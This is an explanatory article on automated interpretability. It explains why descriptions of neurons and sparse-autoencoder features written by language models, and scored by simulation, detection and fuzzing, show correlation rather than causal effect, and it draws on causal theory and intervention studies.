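# Why machine-written descriptions of neurons and features can be correlational rather than causal

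## How a language model describes a neuron or feature, and how the description is scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another neural network in ordinary words. Each description is usually a short phrase, such as *legal terms*, attached to a single *unit*, meaning a neuron or a learned feature. Researchers took up the method because modern networks have too many parts to inspect by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. OpenAI, which applied the method to language models in 2023, also gave a safety motive, which was that it may be hard to tell from a model's outputs alone whether the model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception.

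Readers tend to take such a description to cover both the unit's trigger and its effect. The trigger is the property of the input that makes the unit active, so that changing the property changes the activity. The effect is what changes in the model's later activity or output when the unit's activity changes. A description can predict quite well when a unit is active and still be wrong about either, partly because of how researchers produce and check descriptions.

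### Neurons and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result for each token separately. Both layers add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the residual stream after the last block.

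Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, write the MLP layer in this form:

$$h = \sigma(xW_1)\,W_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Neuron $j$ is the $j$-th number in $\sigma(xW_1)$, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. Column $j$ of $W_1$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and row $j$ of $W_2$ determines what the active neuron adds to the residual stream. Because these weights are different, a description that fits the inputs that activate a neuron does not necessarily fit what the neuron adds.

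### Features and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are hard to describe because many are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated kinds of text. According to the common superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a particular combination of many neurons) instead of its own neuron. This works only if few concepts are present at once.

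Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features out of many. Given an activity vector $x$ from some layer, their SAE computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

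The first equation is the encoder. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each $c_i$ is zero or positive, and $c_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds $x$ by adding up the feature directions $f_i$ (the rows of $M$), each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

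The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the encoder could copy its input, since an SAE usually has more features than $x$ has dimensions.

In this version, the encoder and decoder share a single matrix. For MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues kept more usable features when they gave the two separate matrices. The general form in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also uses separate weights. Like a neuron, a feature of this kind has two sides. The encoder determines when it is active, and its decoder direction determines what it contributes.

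Cunningham and colleagues found SAE features easier to describe than random directions or single dimensions of the residual stream. Descriptions of SAE features predicted activity better, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer. The SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity was also imperfect. Replacing the activity in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small research model, with that reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 25 to 40.

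### From a corpus to a sentence

A similar method appeared earlier in computer vision. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, generated a description of each neuron in an image network from the 15 images that activated it most. They conceded that such images do not fully show what a neuron does in the wider network.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied the idea to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) summarise the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activation of every neuron on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token, called the neuron's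 top-activating examples. They gave these to GPT-4, the explainer, as a list of tokens with their activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), mostly at the research group EleutherAI, built an open-source pipeline for describing SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times. For each feature studied, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, each with at least one token on which the feature was active. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received the excerpts with the active tokens between markers and their activations listed underneath,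 and was told to describe concisely what the examples had in common.

For one feature, the excerpts contained phrases such as *will return to*, *quickly circle back* and *were forced to retreat*. The explainer's answer began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". Writing descriptions this way costs about $200 per million features. The explainer's input does not include near misses, where the feature might have been active but was not, or any information about what the model went on to predict.

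The description also depends on which excerpts the model is given. Given only the top-activating excerpts for one feature, the model described buffers as things that separate or protect. Given excerpts from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned *buff* and the television character Buffy, and the scorer's accuracy in picking out excerpts where the feature was active rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But the wider sample does not always help. For a feature active on text about food and leftovers, the model used it to write a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored little better than chance (0.54), while its description from the top excerpts alone scored 0.89.

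### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A description is a hypothesis about when a unit is active, and researchers test it on further excerpts. The original test is simulation. A language model reads the description and an excerpt and guesses the unit's activation on each token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

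$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means they have no linear relation. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature whose description is about logical operators and conjunctions. In a phrase about the cost of a unit "plus installation and construction costs", the simulating model correctly marked only *plus* as active. The description scored 0.73 over all its excerpts.

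Of the 307,200 descriptions in the 2023 study, just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. When Lee and colleagues reran the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as explainer and a weaker model as simulator, the average score was about 0.12. Scores also depend on the test excerpts. Cunningham and colleagues used five highly activating excerpts and five random ones for each feature, because a small random sample will seldom contain a strong activation of a rare feature. Scores on random excerpts alone were significantly lower.

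Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less and treat the description as a yes-or-no classifier. In one of these tests, detection, the scoring model reads whole excerpts and judges whether the unit is active anywhere in each one. Their prompt includes an example description about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The right answer is yes for an excerpt that mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

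Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The scoring model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. Under the football description, marks around *tight end* are correct, but it would be wrong to mark *defensive* and *to the* in a sentence about a defensive end who speaks to the media.

With 100 excerpts per feature and Llama 70B as the scoring model, Paulo and colleagues put the cost for 100,000 features as follows:

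| Test | What the scoring model predicts | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation on every token | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | Whether the unit is active anywhere in an excerpt | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 |

In their standard setup, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random, so the descriptions carry information about when features are active. Fuzzing scores also correlated fairly well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.69), although the human raters also judged whether a description fits the text on which a feature is active.

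A poor description can still score high on some tests. One feature's description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of token but was too vague about the context. In a July 2024 post on an early version of the pipeline, EleutherAI discussed a feature that is active on the word *stop* after *don't* or *won't*. The description *the word stop* is too broad, but randomly chosen inactive excerpts will rarely contain *stop*, so they provide little evidence against the description.

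Some current work uses harder tests for this reason. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests descriptions on excerpts where the described feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Elsewhere, the basic method has changed little since 2023. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from their top-activating contexts, then used each description to classify 20 held-out excerpts as active or inactive. Its average accuracy was 0.866.

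### What these scores leave out

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all compare a description with recorded activations. None of them requires changing the unit to see what happens. OpenAI wrote that its method explains a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text "without saying anything about its downstream effects". For example, a neuron active on periods might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they are "simply describing a correlation". Paulo and colleagues likewise call their own detection and fuzzing scores "correlational".

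To find out what a unit does, researchers intervene on it, in one of three main ways. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, by setting its activation to zero or to an average. Steering forces a unit's activation up or down while the model generates text. An interchange intervention gives a unit, on one input, the activation it has on another input. For SAE features Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that covers all of these:

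$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at some layer, $D$ holds the decoder directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the feature activations before and after the edit. The kinds of intervention differ only in the value the researcher picks for $z'$.

Descriptions that score well on recorded activations often fail tests of this sort, but few studies run these tests. Feldhus and Kopf list 11 studies that score descriptions by simulation and three that use intervention or steering, and they conclude that "most automated metrics remain correlational". Even their short list of output-based methods includes one that involves no intervention, the surprisal score of Paulo and colleagues, which measures whether a description helps a language model predict the text on which a feature is active.

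A year later, Lamsiyah and colleagues set out levels of evidence for different claims about SAE features. They rate a description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen text, both where the feature is active and where it is not. They use a separate scale for claims about a feature's role in the model's computation, where even moderate support requires a targeted intervention that changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

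## Theory: why predicting a unit's activity does not show what it does

A description such as *legal text* has no verb, so the reader has to infer how the unit relates to legal text. It may mean that legal text triggers the unit, that the unit makes the model produce legal text, or that the unit is a *mediator*, through which legal content in the input influences the model's behaviour. All of these are claims about what would happen if someone changed the input or the unit. But the scores for descriptions come from recordings of a model running on fixed text, with no such changes.

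### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ in cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns it on can infer neither, because the sprinkler's state then no longer depends on the season.

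If a unit in a network is active mostly on legal text, its activity is evidence that a passage is legal text. Switching the unit on would not change the passage, but it might make the model's output more like legal text. That depends on the weights leading out of the unit, and a record of when the unit is active contains no information about those weights.

A larger corpus does not remove the problem, because it only makes the correlation more precise. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) quotes Pearl's definition of a causal concept as "any relationship that cannot be defined from the distribution alone", meaning the joint distribution of the observed variables. To get from a correlation to a claim about an intervention, a researcher needs either an experiment or an assumption about the causal structure.

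*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's "causal ladder" to research on language models. The bottom rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the results of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular output would have been different had one activation been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues put scored descriptions on the bottom rung.

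### The three claims written out

Let $X$ be 1 if the input has the property named in the description and 0 if it does not. Let $A$ be the unit's activation, simplified to 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), and let $Y$ be some measure of the model's output. A good score on recorded text supports this statement:

$$P(A = 1 \mid X = 1) > P(A = 1 \mid X = 0)$$

The trigger claim concerns edits to the input:

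$$P(A = 1 \mid do(X = 1)) > P(A = 1 \mid do(X = 0))$$

Here $do(X = 1)$ means giving a passage the property while leaving the rest of it alone, as far as possible.

The effect claim concerns changes to the unit. If $Y$ is the extent to which the output shows the named property, for instance the total probability the model gives to legal words, the claim is

$$E[Y \mid do(A = 1)] > E[Y \mid do(A = 0)]$$

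The input property $X$ does not appear in this formula, so the effect claim can be true or false of a unit regardless of whether legal text activates it.

For the mediator claim, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give a formal version based on the interchange intervention. If the model processes a base input $b$ while the unit has $A(s)$, its activation on a source input $s$, the output should match the output for the source:

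$$Y_b\big(do(A = A(s))\big) = Y_s \quad \text{for all pairs } b, s$$

Their example is a unit described as *years* and the prompt "The year after 2023 is". Replacing the unit's activation with the one it has when the prompt mentions 2000 should make the model answer 2001. The unit does not have to make the model write "2000", so a unit can mediate a property without promoting it. This is a demanding standard for one neuron, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron's activation had such an effect.

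They also point out that two neurons with the same vague description may have different functions. If both are described as *numerical values*, for example, one in the first layer may detect a number while one in a middle layer helps to compare two numbers.

The average in the effect claim can also hide considerable variation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed individual SAE features in many contexts where they were active and compared how the model's next-token scores changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features tied to static information, such as factual attributes, more often had structured effects, though usually along several directions. Features associated with context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects, which may be impossible to describe correctly in a short phrase.

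### A worked example: the word "court"

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages, 100 of them legal. The word *court* occurs in 90 of the legal passages and in 10 others about tennis or palaces. Suppose also that a unit is active on exactly the passages that contain *court*.

| | Contains *court* (unit active) | No *court* (unit inactive) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not legal | 10 | 890 | 900 |

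If an explainer receives five of the 100 active passages, picked at random, there is a 58% chance that all five are legal. All five also contain *court*, so the examples fit both descriptions, and *legal text* is a reasonable summary of what they share.

To score *legal text*, a simulator guesses 1 for every legal passage and 0 for every other. The correlation between guesses and activations is

$$\rho = \frac{90 \times 890 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 100 \times 900}} = \frac{80{,}000}{90{,}000} \approx 0.89$$

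Used as a yes-or-no classifier, the description is correct for 980 of the 1,000 passages, a far better score than most real neuron descriptions achieve.

Yet legal content is not the trigger. If someone replaces *court* with *tribunal* in a judgment, the unit becomes inactive, although the passage is as legal as before. If someone adds a sentence about a tennis court to a recipe, the unit becomes active. With $C$ for the presence of the word,

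$$P(A = 1 \mid do(X = x, C = c)) = c$$

whatever the value of $x$.

Legal content can still cause the unit's activity indirectly, because writing about law leads people to use the word *court*. If $do(X = 1)$ meant asking an author for a legal passage instead of a recipe, the unit would usually become active. The trigger claim therefore has a definite answer only once the researcher has decided what an edit must leave fixed. Changing the legal content has no effect on this unit if the word is held fixed, while the word determines the unit's activity even when the legal content is held fixed.

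The score also depends on the mix of passages. Adding 100 passages about tennis courts to the corpus would lower the correlation for *legal text* from 0.89 to 0.59 without any change to the model. The description *the word "court"* would score a perfect 1 with or without these passages. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that a label applies to a feature only relative to the set of examples used for comparison. If honesty and formality go together in those examples, we cannot tell from them which one a feature tracks. Correlational scores can favour the right description, but only if someone proposes it and the corpus includes passages for which the rival descriptions make different predictions.

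### Three possible outputs with the same score

Even the correct trigger leaves the unit's output open. Imagine three units, all active exactly on *court*:

- The *promoting unit* makes the model more likely to continue with *house* or *yard*, as in *courthouse* and *courtyard*.
- The *idle unit* has outgoing weights of zero, so it adds nothing to the residual stream.
- The *duplicate unit* also promotes *house* and *yard*, but a second unit is active on the same passages and does the same job. Later layers respond fully if either one is active.

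| Unit | Score of *legal text* | Score of *the word "court"* | Switching it off where *court* occurs | Switching it on elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting | 0.89 | 1 | *house* and *yard* become less likely | *house* and *yard* become more likely |
| Idle | 0.89 | 1 | No change | No change |
| Duplicate | 0.89 | 1 | No change | *house* and *yard* become more likely |

The scores agree because the formula for $\rho$ contains only guesses and activations. The unit's output cannot affect the score indirectly either. In a transformer, a unit's activation depends on earlier layers and its output goes to later ones, so on fixed text a researcher could change all of the unit's outgoing weights without changing any of its recorded activations.

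The duplicate unit is an example of what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination, where several causal pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Switching off one unit is then a poor test of what it does. This kind of redundancy also occurs in real models.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that recording the model's output alongside the activations is not generally enough to show what a unit does. In their simplest example, two internal numbers are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. The first number correlates perfectly with the output, and regressing the output on it gives a slope of 1, yet changing the first number alone does not change the output.

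The general proof uses the same idea. Let $F(h)$ be the output when the model's internal activity is $h$, and let $V$ be the set of all directions in which the observed activity patterns differ from one another. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to everything in $V$ and define a second model:

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta^{\top}(h - h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is one of the observed patterns. For every observed pattern the added term is zero, so the two models produce identical records. But an intervention that moves the activity by $\Delta$ has an extra effect of $\zeta^{\top}\Delta$ in the second model. Since $\zeta$ can have any length and either sign, the records are compatible with an effect of any size in either direction. The result applies whenever the average edit has some part outside $V$. In Guo and colleagues' experiments nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside it, partly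 because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. A larger sample of text would cover more directions.

A researcher with access to the model's weights can predict a feature's effect more accurately than correlation allows, without running every experiment. Guo and colleagues used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in a feature, on SAE features of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When ablating a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on the feature's correlation with the output. The correlation figures are below half because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

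In one of their cases, picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gave *Turkish* a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance score ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

### Encoded and used information

Interpretability researchers met this problem in work on *probes* before automated descriptions became common. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the tense of a verb, from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity encodes the property. But the model uses that information only if changing the activity changes the model's behaviour with respect to the property. The idle unit encodes quite well whether a passage is legal text, but the model does not use that information.

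Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the neurons that best predict a grammatical attribute are not always the ones that most affect the model's output. They studied multilingual BERT, an early language model that represents each word with 768 neurons per layer, and compared three ways of ranking neurons by their relevance to an attribute such as tense, gender or number. They first tested how well a probe could predict the attribute from the top-ranked neurons alone. Then they shifted the activations of those neurons towards the values typical of another tense, gender or number, and counted how often the model's predicted word changed in that attribute but otherwise stayed the same, as when *sleeps* becomes *slept*.

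The ranking that was best at picking small sets of neurons for the probe was usually not the best for changing the output. For English tense in layer 2, altering 150 neurons chosen by that ranking produced the desired change in 26% of predictions. A simple ranking by differences in average activation, which had usually done worse in the probe test, achieved 38% with 30 neurons. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

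They also found that in most settings they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without increasing the model's errors. The model may still use some of those neurons, since duplicates could make up for their removal.

Descriptions written from top-activating examples have the same limitation as probes, since even a high score is evidence only about encoding.

### Effects beyond the next word

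A unit may affect the model's output even if switching it off has no direct effect on the next word, because every later layer can use what the unit adds to the residual stream. The direct effect is only the part of that addition that the model's final step converts into scores for tokens.

A unit can also act through attention. An attention layer computes a query for each position in the text and compares it with a key at each position available to it. The better the match, the more information moves from the key's position to the query's. A unit active on *court* might change the key at that position, so that more information moves from there to a later word such as *ruled*. The unit would then influence how the model processes the sentence without directly promoting any word.

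In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found SAE features with this kind of role. They used the model's weights to predict which features would strongly influence queries or keys in the next layer. To test the predictions, they set each feature's activation to zero and measured the change in attention. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and whose decoder vector had the same norm. Across their tests, removing a query feature typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison feature, and removing a key feature changed it 9 to 37 times as much. These experiments show that the features affect attention, but not how much the change in attention affects the final output.

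By contrast, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed Liu and Deng's test for promoting a coherent group of output tokens. The exact share depends on thresholds they chose. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was close to zero in the first layers and rose to over 50% in the last. A test for promoted words alone would therefore find almost nothing in Llama's early layers, where many features instead match particular input tokens.

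### Descriptions read as claims about triggers only

Supporters of input-based descriptions can accept all of this and reply that the descriptions were only meant to cover what triggers a unit, not its effects. Read that way, a description can be true and useful, and the error lies with readers who take it as a claim about effects too. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept in the input, and does not mention the output.

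A description that only predicts a unit's activity is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to find the legal passages in a large collection, or to discover an unexpected theme in it, needs only a unit that tracks the property, even if the model never uses that unit. Descriptions also help researchers decide which experiments to run, since intervening on hundreds of thousands of units takes a lot of compute. Guo and colleagues say that correlational scores remain useful for finding candidate features. Huang and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of GPT-4's neuron descriptions, grant that the descriptions can help researchers explore hypotheses about a model's computations.

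The reply is sound, but *legal text* is still a wrong description of the "court" unit. A claim about what triggers a unit is itself a claim about an intervention, in this case editing the input, and *legal text* is false as a claim of that kind. The score supports only the weaker claim that the unit is active mostly on legal passages in this corpus. That is enough for searching similar text, but the description would mislead anyone who applied it to sports news.

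Researchers also often use stronger language than this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest more about causes than the method had established. They consider "activates on" suitable for observational results, while "represents" and "encodes" suggest more. Their figure is rough because language models did most of the coding, and the models' labels agreed only moderately. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found a similar problem in a smaller audit. They judged that five of ten hand-picked papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the necessary assumptions, and that three more did so in part.

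When researchers act on a description, it is hardest to treat it as a claim only about what triggers a unit. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers commonly select features by correlation and then steer or ablate them to change the model's behaviour. Whether that works depends on the features' effects, and a description of their triggers provides no evidence about those.

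## Tests on new and edited inputs: does the description name the real trigger?

Researchers can check a description by running the model on text that was not used to write or score it. They can sample this text from a corpus, have a language model write it to fit the description, or edit one aspect of an existing passage and see whether the activation changes. All three methods can show that a description is wrong, but edits test the trigger most directly because they leave the rest of the input unchanged.

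### Words that fit the description

Huang and colleagues tested some of the highest-scoring descriptions from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and picked 300 of these at random. They read each description strictly, as the claim that the neuron is active on every word or phrase that fits the description and on nothing else.

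For each neuron, the researchers built two sets of sentences. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one into a sentence. They then searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit. When the researchers checked the sentences by hand, over 95% were valid.

Let $E$ be the set of strings that fit the description, $Q$ the set of test strings and $a(q)$ the neuron's activation on string $q$. Then

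$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in E\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

On average, 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit its description (recall). The mean F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56. Randomly assigned descriptions scored zero, so the real ones did carry information.

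Some of the misses are hard to reconcile with the descriptions. A neuron with the description *years, specifically four-digit years* was active on 1959 in a sentence about Castro but inactive on 2003 in another. Another neuron, described as covering the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, was active on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

The F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation, so simulation scores may still be informative across the whole scale. Within this range, though, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores.

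A short calculation by Huang and colleagues explains how a bad description can score so well. The original score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its description is *year 2000 and 2001*. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

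$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance is about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong. It would take about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of seeing "2001" at least once. If the test words come from the description itself, half of them are "2001", and precision drops to 0.5.

This test may be too strict, since it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI's explainer was given only the strongest examples, and a neuron may be faintly active on all sorts of words, so the low threshold could explain much of the low recall. But it cannot explain the low precision, because it makes it easier for a fitting word to count as a success.

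### Weaker activations

Paulo and colleagues measured how description scores vary with activation strength, using more than 500 SAE features. They sorted each feature's active excerpts into ten equal groups by strength. They scored each description on ten excerpts from every group and on 100 excerpts where the feature was inactive.

Descriptions written from top-activating examples were the best at ruling out inactive excerpts, but they missed more of the active ones, especially the weakly active ones. They scored lower overall than descriptions written from a sample of all active excerpts. Scoring them only on strong activations, as was common, would have hidden this problem.

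How serious this is depends on what the weak activations contain. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that in language models they are mostly on related material. A neuron for Donald Trump was weakly active on MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and one for the Titanic on other voyages and steam engines. Descriptions of these neurons from top examples would be too narrow but right about the subject. But in the *buffers* and *Buffy* case, the weaker examples showed that the common element was spelling, so the description from top examples gave the wrong kind of trigger.

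### A different corpus, a different description

Top-activating examples also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. They ranked the sentences by single coordinates of BERT's last-layer sentence vector, and called each coordinate a neuron. People looked for the patterns in this study, but a language model that works from top-activating examples faces the same difficulty.

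The sentences from the question site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from a collection of novels showed characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. A description based on any one of these datasets would have been clear and convincing.

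To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. The top sentences for random directions looked just as coherent as those for neurons, even though a random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates and there is no reason to expect it to represent a concept. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit tracks that pattern.

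Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different group of neighbours in each one. Differences between annotators also contributed, because some found patterns much more readily than others.

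They did find signs of more general meaning. Within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation increased in 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs they examined, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce, but nobody could identify those neurons from one dataset's top sentences.

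A more varied corpus should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for the Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's top examples all came from one part of it. The choice between two broad corpora can also matter. In Paulo and colleagues' SAE with 131,000 features, 15% of features were never active in 10 million tokens of one web corpus. With the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, 1% were never active.

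### Separate scores for separate failures

A single score does not reveal in what way a description is wrong. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use several. Their *clarity* score is based on new text. A language model writes passages that fit the description, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on random natural text. The score is

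$$G = \left| 2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1 \right|$$

where $a_c$ is the activation on a passage that fits and $a_n$ the activation on one that does not. A score of 1 means complete separation. Because of the absolute value, a unit also gets a high score if its activation is reliably lower on fitting text.

*Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural text, which the researchers sample at different activation strengths. A language model judges whether each sample fits the description, and the researchers discard unclear cases. *Purity* uses these same samples, ranked by activation, and measures whether other kinds of text also activate the unit strongly:

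$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of samples above the $j$-th activation threshold that fit the description, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting samples that lie above that threshold. Puri and colleagues use the activation to predict whether the text fits the description, whereas Huang and colleagues use the description to predict the activation, so one group's precision corresponds to the other's recall.

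One feature was active on the idiom *under one's belt*, but its description was only *belt*. The description scored well on responsiveness and purity because the natural samples with high activations contained the word, but it scored badly on clarity because passages written about belts rarely contain the idiom. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of descriptions in a structured language, later used the same measures.

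Puri and colleagues also examined 1,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much newer model than GPT-2 XL. The descriptions came from an explainer trained to favour high simulation scores. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were barely better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. The weakness that Huang and colleagues found in 2023 therefore also occurs in a newer model.

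Tests with human raters have often had a similar gap. Most studies of image networks had people rate how well a description matched a neuron's top-activating images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (since retitled *Beyond Top Activations*) that this measures only recall. It doesn't test whether other images that fit the description also activate the neuron.

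They set out to estimate the correlation over the whole dataset instead. With three raters per image, that would cost about $600 for a single description. A small random sample is cheaper but will often contain no fitting image at all. They therefore favour images that have an unusual activation and that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, rates as a likely fit. They then correct for the uneven sampling:

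$$\hat\rho = \frac{w_1 A_1 C_1 + w_2 A_2 C_2 + \dots + w_n A_n C_n}{n}$$

In this formula $n$ is the number of images in the sample, $A_i$ is the standardised activation on image $i$, and $C_i$ is the standardised human judgement of whether the image fits. The weight $w_i$ is the image's chance of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

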